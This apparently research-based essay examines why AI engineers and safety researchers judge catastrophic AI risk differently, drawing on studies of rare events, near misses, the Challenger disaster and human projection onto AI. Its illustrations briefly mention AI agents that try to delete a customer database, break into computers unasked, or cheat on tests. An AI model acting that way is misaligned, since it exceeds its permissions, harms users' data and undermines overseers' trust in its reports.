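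A survey that asks developers only whether they trust an AI tool's accuracy could get the same answer from one who has seen capability failures and one who has seen control failures. Their reasons for distrust would be more informative, because the two kinds of failure can suggest opposite conclusions about the danger.

Willingness to use AI is also separate from worry about its risks. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who understand AI less tend to be more receptive to using it, partly because it seems magical to them. Understanding how a model works may therefore reduce someone's enthusiasm without making them more afraid.

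### Who ends up in which job

Safety researchers worry more than product engineers, but that may be because worried people become safety researchers. This effect alone could produce a large gap. Suppose an AI company hires 1,000 people, 200 of whom are worried about catastrophe, and working with AI never changes anybody's mind. Half of the worried people join safety teams, along with 40 of the 800 who are not worried. Then 71% of the 140 people on safety teams are worried, compared with 12% of the 860 people in other jobs. If half of the worried people in those other jobs then resign, the share there drops to 6%.

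In a survey at that point, 71% of safety staff and 6% of everyone else would say they feared catastrophe. Readers would be wrong to conclude from this gap either that studying dangerous behaviour alerts people to real risks or that building real products rids them of unfounded fears.

Worried employees of AI companies have reasons both to leave and to stay. In 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10% and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

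Samuel Marks of Anthropic had the impression that senior staff were more concerned. If worried employees mostly left, we would expect long-serving staff to be calmer than newcomers. But nobody seems to have published figures on how many worried employees leave.

The interviews are a good example of selection. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. His view doesn't show what a typical employee of either company thinks.

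Selection also starts before anyone is hired. A student who thinks AI will do mostly harm may choose a different career, which would make AI experts more hopeful than the public even if studying AI had no effect on them. A student who thinks AI could end the world may go into AI to prevent that. Both choices would affect the average expert's opinion, and surveys of people already in the field can't separate their effects from those of the work itself.

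### A survey that could tell the difference

A better survey would ask people about catastrophic risk before they start working with AI, then ask the same people again every year. If product engineers were already less worried than safety researchers on their first day, the difference came from selection. If the two groups started with the same views and later diverged, their work or their colleagues changed them. Researchers would have to keep surveying people who left the field, since otherwise a company's staff could appear to become less worried just because its worried employees had resigned.

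The survey would also need a better measure of contact than job title, which is a poor guide to what somebody has seen. Respondents could report how many hours they spent in the past month fixing deployed products, training models, red teaming or in ordinary use, and whether they had access to unreleased models. They could also describe the most serious failure they had seen, so that the researchers could classify it as a capability failure or a control failure. The researchers would ask about trust in today's outputs separately from the chance of catastrophe, and would use AI Impacts' wording for the second question so that the answers could be compared.

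For the effect of using a new model, a company could run an experiment. AI companies often give staff access to a new model in stages, so they could choose at random who goes first and question everybody before the first stage and again before the second. The calculation would then be simple:

effect of access = change among staff who have the model − change among staff still waiting

Suppose both groups begin with an average estimate of 12%. A month later, the average is 20% among the people with access and 15% among those still waiting. Access accounts for 5 points of the first group's 8-point rise. The other 3 points came from something that reached both groups, such as a frightening news story.

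If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the company would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. A large AI company could manage this, though the sample would be far larger than Field's. Staff with access would talk to those without it, which would make the effect look smaller. Randomising whole teams would be better, but would take more people. Employees would also need to believe that their managers could never see their individual answers, so an outside group would have to run the survey. The company would also have to agree in advance to publish the result.

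The experiment would measure how a month with a new model affects people's opinions, the kind of contact that alarmed some of GPT-4's early testers. No company can randomly assign people to spend ten years fixing broken software, so the yearly survey is probably the best way to study the effects of that longer experience. It would have to start with students who haven't yet chosen between product work and safety research.

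## Can long experience without disaster make a danger look small?

Psychologists can give volunteers a few minutes with a gamble whose odds the experimenter knows, as a stand-in for years of work with a dangerous technology. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports such an experiment with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. The students chose one gamble from each pair and played it for small amounts of real money. Half read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unmarked buttons, one for each gamble, and each press showed a random result from that gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing.

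The table gives the share of students who took the first option in each pair, with wins and losses in points worth two cents each:

| Choice | Read the odds | Pressed the buttons |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4, or 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or losing 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or losing 3 for sure | 72% | 44% |
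| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third pair most resembles a rare accident. Students who had learned the odds by pressing buttons were twice as likely to risk the big loss as students who had read them. In all six pairs, the button-pressers chose as if the rare result mattered less than its odds warranted, though the difference in the second pair was small enough to be due to chance.

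One reason is that the students stopped sampling early. The median was 15 presses, or about seven per button, and someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a result that comes up one time in ten. Of the 25 students who sampled the third pair, 12 saw the big loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that the students had reasoned normally from misleading samples. They reanalysed the original data using prospect theory, a standard account of risky choice in which people give rare outcomes too much weight. The theory correctly predicted only 27% of the button-pressers' choices from the true odds, but 69% from the frequencies each student had seen. Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students,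 who estimated the frequencies they had seen very accurately.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They agree that small samples are the largest cause of the gap. But a gap remained even when the frequencies people saw nearly matched the true odds, so something else must contribute. The recency effect is one candidate, but only ten of 21 studies found that people gave later results more weight; nine found no such effect and two found the reverse. The gap was about 20 percentage points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and much smaller when they chose between two gambles.

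How to correct an experienced engineer's judgment depends on why it is wrong. A warning about bias might help engineers who misread what they have seen, but those who read it correctly and just haven't seen enough need other people's records.

Applying these results to people who debug AI systems requires a large inference, because Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of up to 20% as rare. The inference depends mostly on whether a person's own experience is too limited to include the rare event. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of a doctor who judges a childhood vaccine only from personal experience. If the vaccine causes a seizure in two out of 10,000 children, the doctor would have to give 3,466 shots to have an even chance of seeing one.

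An engineer who judges a model from his own sessions is in much the same position. But one who handles bug reports for a popular product may well hear about a fault that affects one conversation in a million, because millions of people use the product. Rare failures are probably overrepresented in what she sees, at least the kinds that users notice and report.

### What can a quiet record show?

Suppose a disaster has probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. Then:

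chance of no disaster in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 trials without one is about 37%. If 1,000 engineers each ran 1,000 trials, about 370 would see no disaster, another 370 would see one, and 260 would see more than one. The first 370 could truthfully say that they had never seen a disaster, although they had worked with the same dangerous system as everyone else.

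A record without disasters is still evidence that the danger is small. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that the chance of disaster on each trial is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. After 1,000 trials without disaster, she should put the probability of the higher figure at about 27%, and after 5,000 at less than 1%. But if the higher figure were 1 in 100,000, then 5,000 trials without disaster would only lower its probability from 50% to 49%.

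A long quiet period can also justify confidence about tomorrow without justifying much confidence about the next 20 years. Nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in March 1944. Hertwig and Wulff consider someone who has lived there for 20 years, and apply a rule from the mathematician Laplace. After n quiet days, the rule gives the chance of another quiet day as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which here is more than 99.9%. But the same rule gives only about a 50% chance that the next 20 years will all be quiet. The rule is crude because it ignores everything geologists know, but it shows that a resident can be right to feel safe each day and still have good reason to move.

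All of this assumes that the danger comes from the system the engineer has been watching. A quiet record says even less about systems that nobody has built yet, which are what most people who fear an AI catastrophe have in mind. The chance of disaster from the next system is:

s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the next AI system will resemble present ones in every way that matters, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it doesn't. A long record without disaster can push the estimated risk from a similar system towards zero, but the overall chance of disaster can't fall below 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. To lower it further, the engineer needs a reason to think that the next system will be similar or that a different one would be safe, and more time with the present system provides neither.

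Hertwig and Wulff also discuss risks where people have neither experience nor a description of the odds, as may have been the case for researchers in Wuhan when the first reports of COVID-19 appeared. They say research on the gap between description and experience is "mute" about such risks. A catastrophe caused by future AI is nearly such a risk, even for people who have read a lot about it, because nobody can tell them the odds.

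### Near misses

A safety record can look better than it is if people count lucky escapes as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In different versions, the manager's decisions led to success, failure or a near miss, in which luck helped to avert failure. People rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and only failure made a clear difference.

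Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, everyone saw data on failures, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses. Those who read it tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds. An engineer might therefore give a sober estimate of a danger but still act as if it were smaller.

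Surviving a near miss can be a good reason to feel safer, for example if a house withstands a mudslide because it is sturdy. In an article on PreventionWeb, the near-miss researchers describe a house that survives only because of where some trees happen to stand. Its owner could conclude either that mudslides are a serious threat or that they are nothing to worry about. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people underestimate later dangers when they interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur".

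Professional knowledge doesn't reliably protect against this. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that near misses involving floods and hurricanes made both professional risk experts and members of the public less cautious. But AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* claims that safety professionals routinely see near misses as warnings and that almost no one else does. Both could be right, since calculating risks and preventing accidents are different jobs.

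People who debug AI agents probably meet the conditions for this effect. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer database and fails only because its password expired that morning. The engineer corrects the agent's instructions, renews the password and closes the ticket. They could easily remember this as a harmless bug, though only luck saved the data. If someone had deliberately denied the agent permission to delete anything, the engineer would have better reason to feel reassured, because a safeguard had worked. Ng described the break-in at Hugging Face as a set of engineering problems to be solved. How reassuring that is also depends on whether safeguards or luck limited the damage.

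The effect is much less likely in someone who debugs a program that labels photographs, since few of the program's errors come close to disaster. These claims about AI are inferred from studies of project managers, floods and hurricanes.

### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had burned through. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights, but those flights had all returned safely.

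In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that led to the Challenger disaster the "normalisation of deviance". When engineers first found an eroded O-ring, the damage was not what the design had predicted. Both engineers and managers studied it, found reasons to consider it tolerable, and kept the shuttle flying. Similar damage on a later flight then fell within past experience, and slightly worse damage was only a small step beyond it. In Vaughan's account, nobody had to break the rules or knowingly gamble with lives, because each decision looked reasonable next to the one before.

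The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, described the same process in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (Feynman, 1986). On one earlier flight, a ring had eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a test had shown that a ring would fail only when cut three times as deep. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all. He argued that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through when the bridge first carries its expected load. He compared NASA's reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

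Standards for the main engines slipped too. US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had failed.

The same thing could happen in AI only if a known fault kept recurring without serious harm and a group under pressure to release kept deciding whether it was acceptable. Teams that release AI models seem to fit. For example, a team might delay one model because it cheats on tests, then a few models later just list cheating as a known issue. This is a conjecture, and it applies less to an engineer who fixes bugs but has no say in releases.

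Feynman saw no sign that the group that checked the shuttle's flight software was gradually fooling itself in this way. An independent team tested each new version as if it were a customer who distrusted the developers. If the team found an error, which had happened only about six times, everyone treated it as very serious and studied its origin, even though the software had not yet flown. However, managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests.

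### Why did the engineers worry more than the managers?

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttle's flight record was too short to show how risky it was. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would all go well. But a range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed. He thought special care might bring the failure rate for a single rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

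NASA went on to lose two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million, so the engineers were much closer to the truth.

But being close to the hardware did not always make people more worried. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines alone would cause a failure:

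| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were far more confident than the other engineers. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the failure record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems.

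Unlike many people who debug AI, NASA's engineers could see smaller versions of the accident they feared. An eroded ring is partway to a ring that burns through, and similar rings would be on the next flight. Managers could more easily think of the earlier flights simply as successes. A chatbot that miscounts chairs is not partway to a catastrophe, and the system people fear may not exist yet. An agent that breaks into a computer without being asked is a better comparison to the eroded ring. If the analogy with NASA holds, engineers who see control failures should worry more than those who see only capability failures, but one famous accident is weak evidence for that prediction.

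### Workers who need to feel safe

Feynman suggested two reasons for management's low figure. NASA may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or its managers may have sincerely believed what they said. Both could be partly true if people tend to believe what suits them.

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens assumed that people prefer some beliefs to others, have some control over what they believe, and tend to keep a belief once they have adopted it. In their model, a worker in a dangerous factory finds fear unpleasant and so comes to believe that the job is safe. If good safety equipment later becomes available, the worker may see no reason to pay for it.

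In a simplified version of their model, this belief benefits the worker as long as:

relief from fear > chance that protection becomes available × loss from not using it

Suppose the relief of believing his job is safe is worth $2,000 to a worker. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance that safety equipment will become available that would save him $5,000 on average, after its cost, and that he won't buy it if he thinks the job is safe. The false belief then costs him an expected $1,000, which is less than the relief is worth, so he is better off holding it.

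This explanation doesn't require long experience. Within days of accepting a job, a new worker could come to believe it was safe, before seeing enough to judge.

Applying the theory to people who debug AI is again an inference, and its conditions hold only in part. An engineer's opinion has almost no effect on whether AI will kill him, so a false belief does him even less harm than it does the factory worker. But changing jobs would not protect him, since a catastrophe could reach him wherever he worked. Believing that AI is safe would spare him fear, which anyone might want to avoid, and perhaps guilt about his work.

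An engineer who fixes a shop's chatbot probably has little to feel guilty about. People who train the most powerful models have more reason for guilt, and usually more money at stake, so the theory predicts they will be especially calm. Some are, but others, such as Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, are among the most alarmed. Motives can also push people toward alarm, since a safety researcher's career may depend on others taking the danger seriously.

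Engineers may be calm because they haven't seen a serious control failure, or because they need to feel safe. In the first case, detailed records of other people's incidents should make them more worried. In the second, they will tend to find reasons to dismiss the records, and may take them more seriously after moving to a job outside AI. Researchers could test this by showing the same kind of record to engineers before and after such a move, although some people may change jobs because they are already worried.

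## How do people generalise from one striking failure or success?

The students who learned odds by pressing buttons gave rare events too little weight, often because they had hardly seen any. Someone who has seen a rare and striking event can make the opposite mistake by letting it outweigh everything else they know.

### Names that come easily to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, reported ten experiments on the availability heuristic. In one, volunteers heard a recording of 39 names. Half the lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other half had the sexes reversed. Richard Nixon counted as very famous, and the US senator William Fulbright as less famous. When asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 of 99 volunteers wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names. Another 86 volunteers wrote down the names they remembered, recalling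 on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

Tversky and Kahneman didn't think it was foolish to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, since common things are usually easier to recall. The habit misleads people when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. An AI failure can be memorable because it is funny and thousands of people have shared it online, which is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

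The experiment did not show why the famous names seemed more numerous. People may have recalled more of them, or may just have noticed how easily they came to mind. In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues separated these explanations by asking people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of being assertive but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because the last few examples were hard to find. This suggested that ease mattered more than content. But when Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson pooled 263 studies of this kind in 2018, they found that the feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which made the effect look larger than it was.

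If how easily examples come to mind does affect people's judgments of risk, an engineer who has to name three ways AI could cause a disaster might end up more worried than one who has to name twelve. This is only a guess, since these experiments were about other subjects.

### Losing faith in an algorithm

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people respond when they see a machine make mistakes. In their first study, 361 volunteers played admissions officers and predicted from real applications how well business students had done. A statistical model predicted the same students' performance. Some volunteers first saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each volunteer then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction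 within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model missed by an average of 22 percentiles on the paid predictions, compared with 27 for the volunteers. But volunteers who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. The same thing happened when people chose between the model and another person's predictions. It also happened when volunteers predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

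Across five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and 610 of them saw the model outperform the human. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these 610 people were clearly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance.

In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because a model that misses by 22 percentiles is not very good, but people were wrong to compare it with perfection when the only alternative was worse.

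Later research limits the finding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and her colleagues found that people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than other people did, and their accuracy suffered. Logg's results are compatible with the earlier finding because her participants mostly had not watched the algorithm fail. In the 2015 studies, too, people who had not seen the model at work were more confident in it than in the human.

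People sometimes rely on a machine even after seeing it fail. In 2016 Paul Robinette and his colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. Fear and an unfamiliar building may have made them more willing to follow it. But people also expect too much of AI when nothing is urgent. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that they overestimate how much it helps with simple tasks that take less than five minutes without it.

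All these studies are about whether people rely on a machine. An engineer who stops relying on one doesn't necessarily change his mind about its dangers. He might conclude that a system with such obvious faults is too weak to threaten anyone, but none of these experiments tested whether people make that inference.

### From one answer to the next

A forecasting algorithm does one job, but people who use a language model have to guess how well it will do at thousands of jobs after seeing it try a few. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this guess. Online participants saw a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples,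 using questions from 79 standard AI tests on subjects from chemistry to moral philosophy.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other; an answer about a television comedy didn't affect what they expected of its arithmetic. The researchers trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. On average, it predicted a 0.46 probability of a change after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. For example, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect people's expectations of the model in chemistry, but a wrong answer would probably lower them.

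Reacting more often to failures than to successes can be reasonable. If people expect a model to be right most of the time, a wrong answer is more informative than a right one, just as a rare success was more informative for the engineer in the earlier example.

People's inferences about what a model can do don't match how its abilities are distributed. When people saw Llama 2 answer an economics question correctly, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also worked out one player's position after some football teammates had swapped places, then failed at an almost identical problem.

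A more capable model can do worse in practice if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and his colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do advanced calculus but, oddly, not basic calculus. A user who tries both might give the first model only arithmetic questions, which it would answer correctly, but would probably trust the second with all of mathematics. If the questions are evenly divided among arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus, the second model will get a third of them wrong.

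The researchers found some evidence of this in real models. They compared eight models by how well people's expectations would match the models' answers. GPT-4 came first when misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. It came last when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as doubting a right one, but the eight scores then differed very little, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392. The expectations also came from the program, not directly from people. The participants saw only one answer at a time, whereas an engineer may see hundreds a day.

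### Easy for people, hard for machines

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute some of these errors to what they call "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for a machine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student answers 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student answers 80% and 15%. A teacher who sees one answer can then calculate the chance that the student is strong. Now suppose that an AI system is also equally likely to be strong or weak, but that human difficulty makes no difference to it. A strong system answers 90% of all questions, and a weak one answers 70%. The table compares the two cases:

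| What the observer sees | Chance that a student is strong | Chance that the AI system is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at an easy question | 9% | 25% |
| Failure at a hard question | 32% | 25% |
| Success at an easy question | 55% | 56% |
| Success at a hard question | 80% | 56% |

The teacher's reasoning is right for students, because strong students rarely fail easy questions and weak students rarely answer hard ones correctly. Those two results are therefore the most informative. Someone who judges the AI system the same way will overreact to those results. Seeing it fail an easy question will lower their confidence to 9% when it should be 25%, and seeing it answer a hard one correctly will raise their confidence to 80% when it should be 56%.

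Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from school mathematics tests and measured how hard each one was for adults. A 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for people, and did about equally well on the questions people found easy and the ones they found hard. Another group of participants predicted either ChatGPT's answers or another person's, and earned money for accuracy. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that were harder for people, but the decline they predicted was only about half as steep as for a person. Seeing ChatGPT fail at a question lowered their expectations more if the question was easy for people, and seeing it succeed raised them more if the question was hard.

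Experience didn't fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a question to a person or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI got 66% of each right, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard questions. Half the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a person, and the other half with a plain "black box". After all 60 rounds, 34% of the first group chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the second. A majority in both groups found the best policy, but a striking number of people didn't, even after so much feedback.

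Odd mistakes also put people off more than ordinary ones. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice, some more understandable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice about where to install the seat misses the point, but advice about baby food seems absurd. Participants who saw the stranger mistakes lost about 75% more trust, and only 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Fewer of them went on to use it (1.3% against 3.3%), but that is a difference of only about nine people. Both kinds of mistake came from the same chatbot, which usually gave good answers, so the strange ones were not a sign of a worse system.

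The hypothesis has a simple mathematical form:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

A person with λ = 1 assumes that AI finds the same things hard as people do, and a person with λ = 0 knows what AI actually finds hard. Practitioners should have a lower λ than the public, at least for tasks they have often seen AI attempt. An engineer who knows that language models process text in chunks of several letters won't be surprised when a model miscounts the letters in a word. But the engineer may know no more than anyone else about how well the model could plan a cyberattack. The participants in these experiments were members of the public, so the experiments didn't measure how much λ falls with professional experience.

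How hard a task is for people is also sometimes a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found that AI agents fail more often at software tasks that take people longer, at least for tasks that take people between seconds and many hours. Someone who saw an agent finish a programming job that takes a person eight hours would be right to expect it to manage most ten-minute ones. Projection misleads people mainly when difficulty for people doesn't match difficulty for AI, as in the school tests.

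### The misspelt word and the passed exam

When people talk about AI risk, they wrongly generalise from single failures as well as single successes. ChatGPT, for example, became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A person who couldn't count those letters would probably be unable to do much else, so the mistake makes the model look too stupid to be dangerous. But a model that miscounts letters may still be good at finding flaws in a bank's software, because the two tasks have little in common.

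ChatGPT also passed an exam in a business-school course. A person who passes such an exam can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, notice an obvious mistake and keep working on a project for a month. People take these abilities for granted, so a model that passes the exam seems to have them too. The biology exam that Gates chose for GPT-4 would have been a sensible test of a student's critical thinking. Someone who infers from an exam result that a model could escape its developers' control is assuming it has abilities that the exam didn't measure.

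Projection may also help explain why people with similar experience disagree so sharply. Current systems are unusually likely to fail at something easy and succeed at something hard. Suppose two engineers judge the same system as if it were a student, using the numbers in the table. If one sees an easy failure, he will put the chance that the system is strong at 9%, while a colleague who sees a hard success will put it at 80%. The evidence justifies 25% and 56%, so they should still disagree, but by less than half as much. Over time each should see both kinds of result, and their opinions should move closer together unless they mostly talk about the first result they saw.

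### Does using a model change how worried people are?

The most direct test of the recency effect would measure people's concern about catastrophic risk, let them use a strong model or watch a demonstration, and measure their concern again that day and some weeks later. A control group would do something else instead of using the model or watching the demonstration. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all this, so the size and duration of the effect are unknown.

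*Safety Nudges* (2026) used surveys to test a tool meant to make people more aware of risky behaviour by chatbots, such as flattery, manipulation and invented facts. In a survey after using the tool, people reported whether it had made them more aware of potential harms and, separately, how concerned they were about particular risks. Researchers should keep these questions apart, since a person could notice a danger more often without worrying about it more. But the survey covered everyday risks of using chatbots, so it couldn't show whether anyone's fear of catastrophe had changed.

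*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) surveyed 12 people before and after a workshop. Their average trust in a chatbot's advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, but their general attitude to AI improved from 3.23 to 3.59. Whether the workshop seems to have made people more negative or more positive about AI therefore depends on which measure is used. With 12 people and no control group, either change could be due to chance. The attitude scale included the item "I think AI is dangerous", but the total combines ten items, so it doesn't show whether anyone became more afraid.

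Very brief contact can change some opinions. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with a chatbot or another person. The conversation shifted people's preferences about using AI for support in future, even if they had not chosen to talk to a chatbot. But the researchers asked about these preferences straight after the conversation, when any recency effect would be strongest. Deciding whether to confide in a chatbot again is also very different from judging whether AI could kill people.

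Larger studies have measured concern about catastrophe, but they measured it after people had read or heard about the risk. An experiment summarised in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* gave more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI's risks. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, although people remained more worried about present harms such as disinformation and job losses. By contrast, the passages Field gave AI experts barely changed their opinions, perhaps because the experts had heard the arguments before or because his sample was small.

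For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate after the event was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. That is seven times the median in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, though the question was different. People who chose to attend were probably already more worried than most, and there was no control group of people who didn't attend. The event also consisted of arguments about AI, which can persuade people who have never used a model.

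A company that ran the staged-access experiment described earlier could look for a recency effect by adding a third survey a month or two later. If concern rises by 5 points when staff first get a new model and stays there after the novelty wears off, the staff have probably learned something. If it falls back by 4 points although nobody has learned anything reassuring, most of the rise came from how recent and vivid the experience was.

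Researchers without access to a new model could do a cheaper version. They would show two groups the same ten outputs, nine ordinary and one startling, with the startling one first for one group and last for the other. Both groups would have the same evidence, so:

recency effect = average concern when the startling output came last − average concern when it came first

The participants should include engineers as well as members of the public, because people who see AI outputs all day may not be less affected by the most recent one.

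## When does a practitioner's intuition count as expert knowledge?

Experience can make people very good at judgments they can't explain, though it can also mislead them. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how, but researchers identified the signs they were using by asking them about particular cases. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

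The psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He felt he got to know each candidate and could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) mostly agreed about when to trust expert intuition. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent his career studying its successes and Kahneman had spent his studying its failures.

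### What a good hunch needs

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. An expert notices a cue in the situation that matches a pattern they have learned, and recalls the answer from memory. This works only if the environment contains cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

A burning building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs, and a fire commander with ten years of experience has had many chances to learn them. But hardly any public signs show that a share price is about to rise, because traders would already have acted on them. A commander's hunch about a building therefore deserves more trust than a trader's hunch about a share, even if the trader has worked for longer. Chance doesn't rule out skill, since good poker players lose many hands but still learn which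 bets are favourable.

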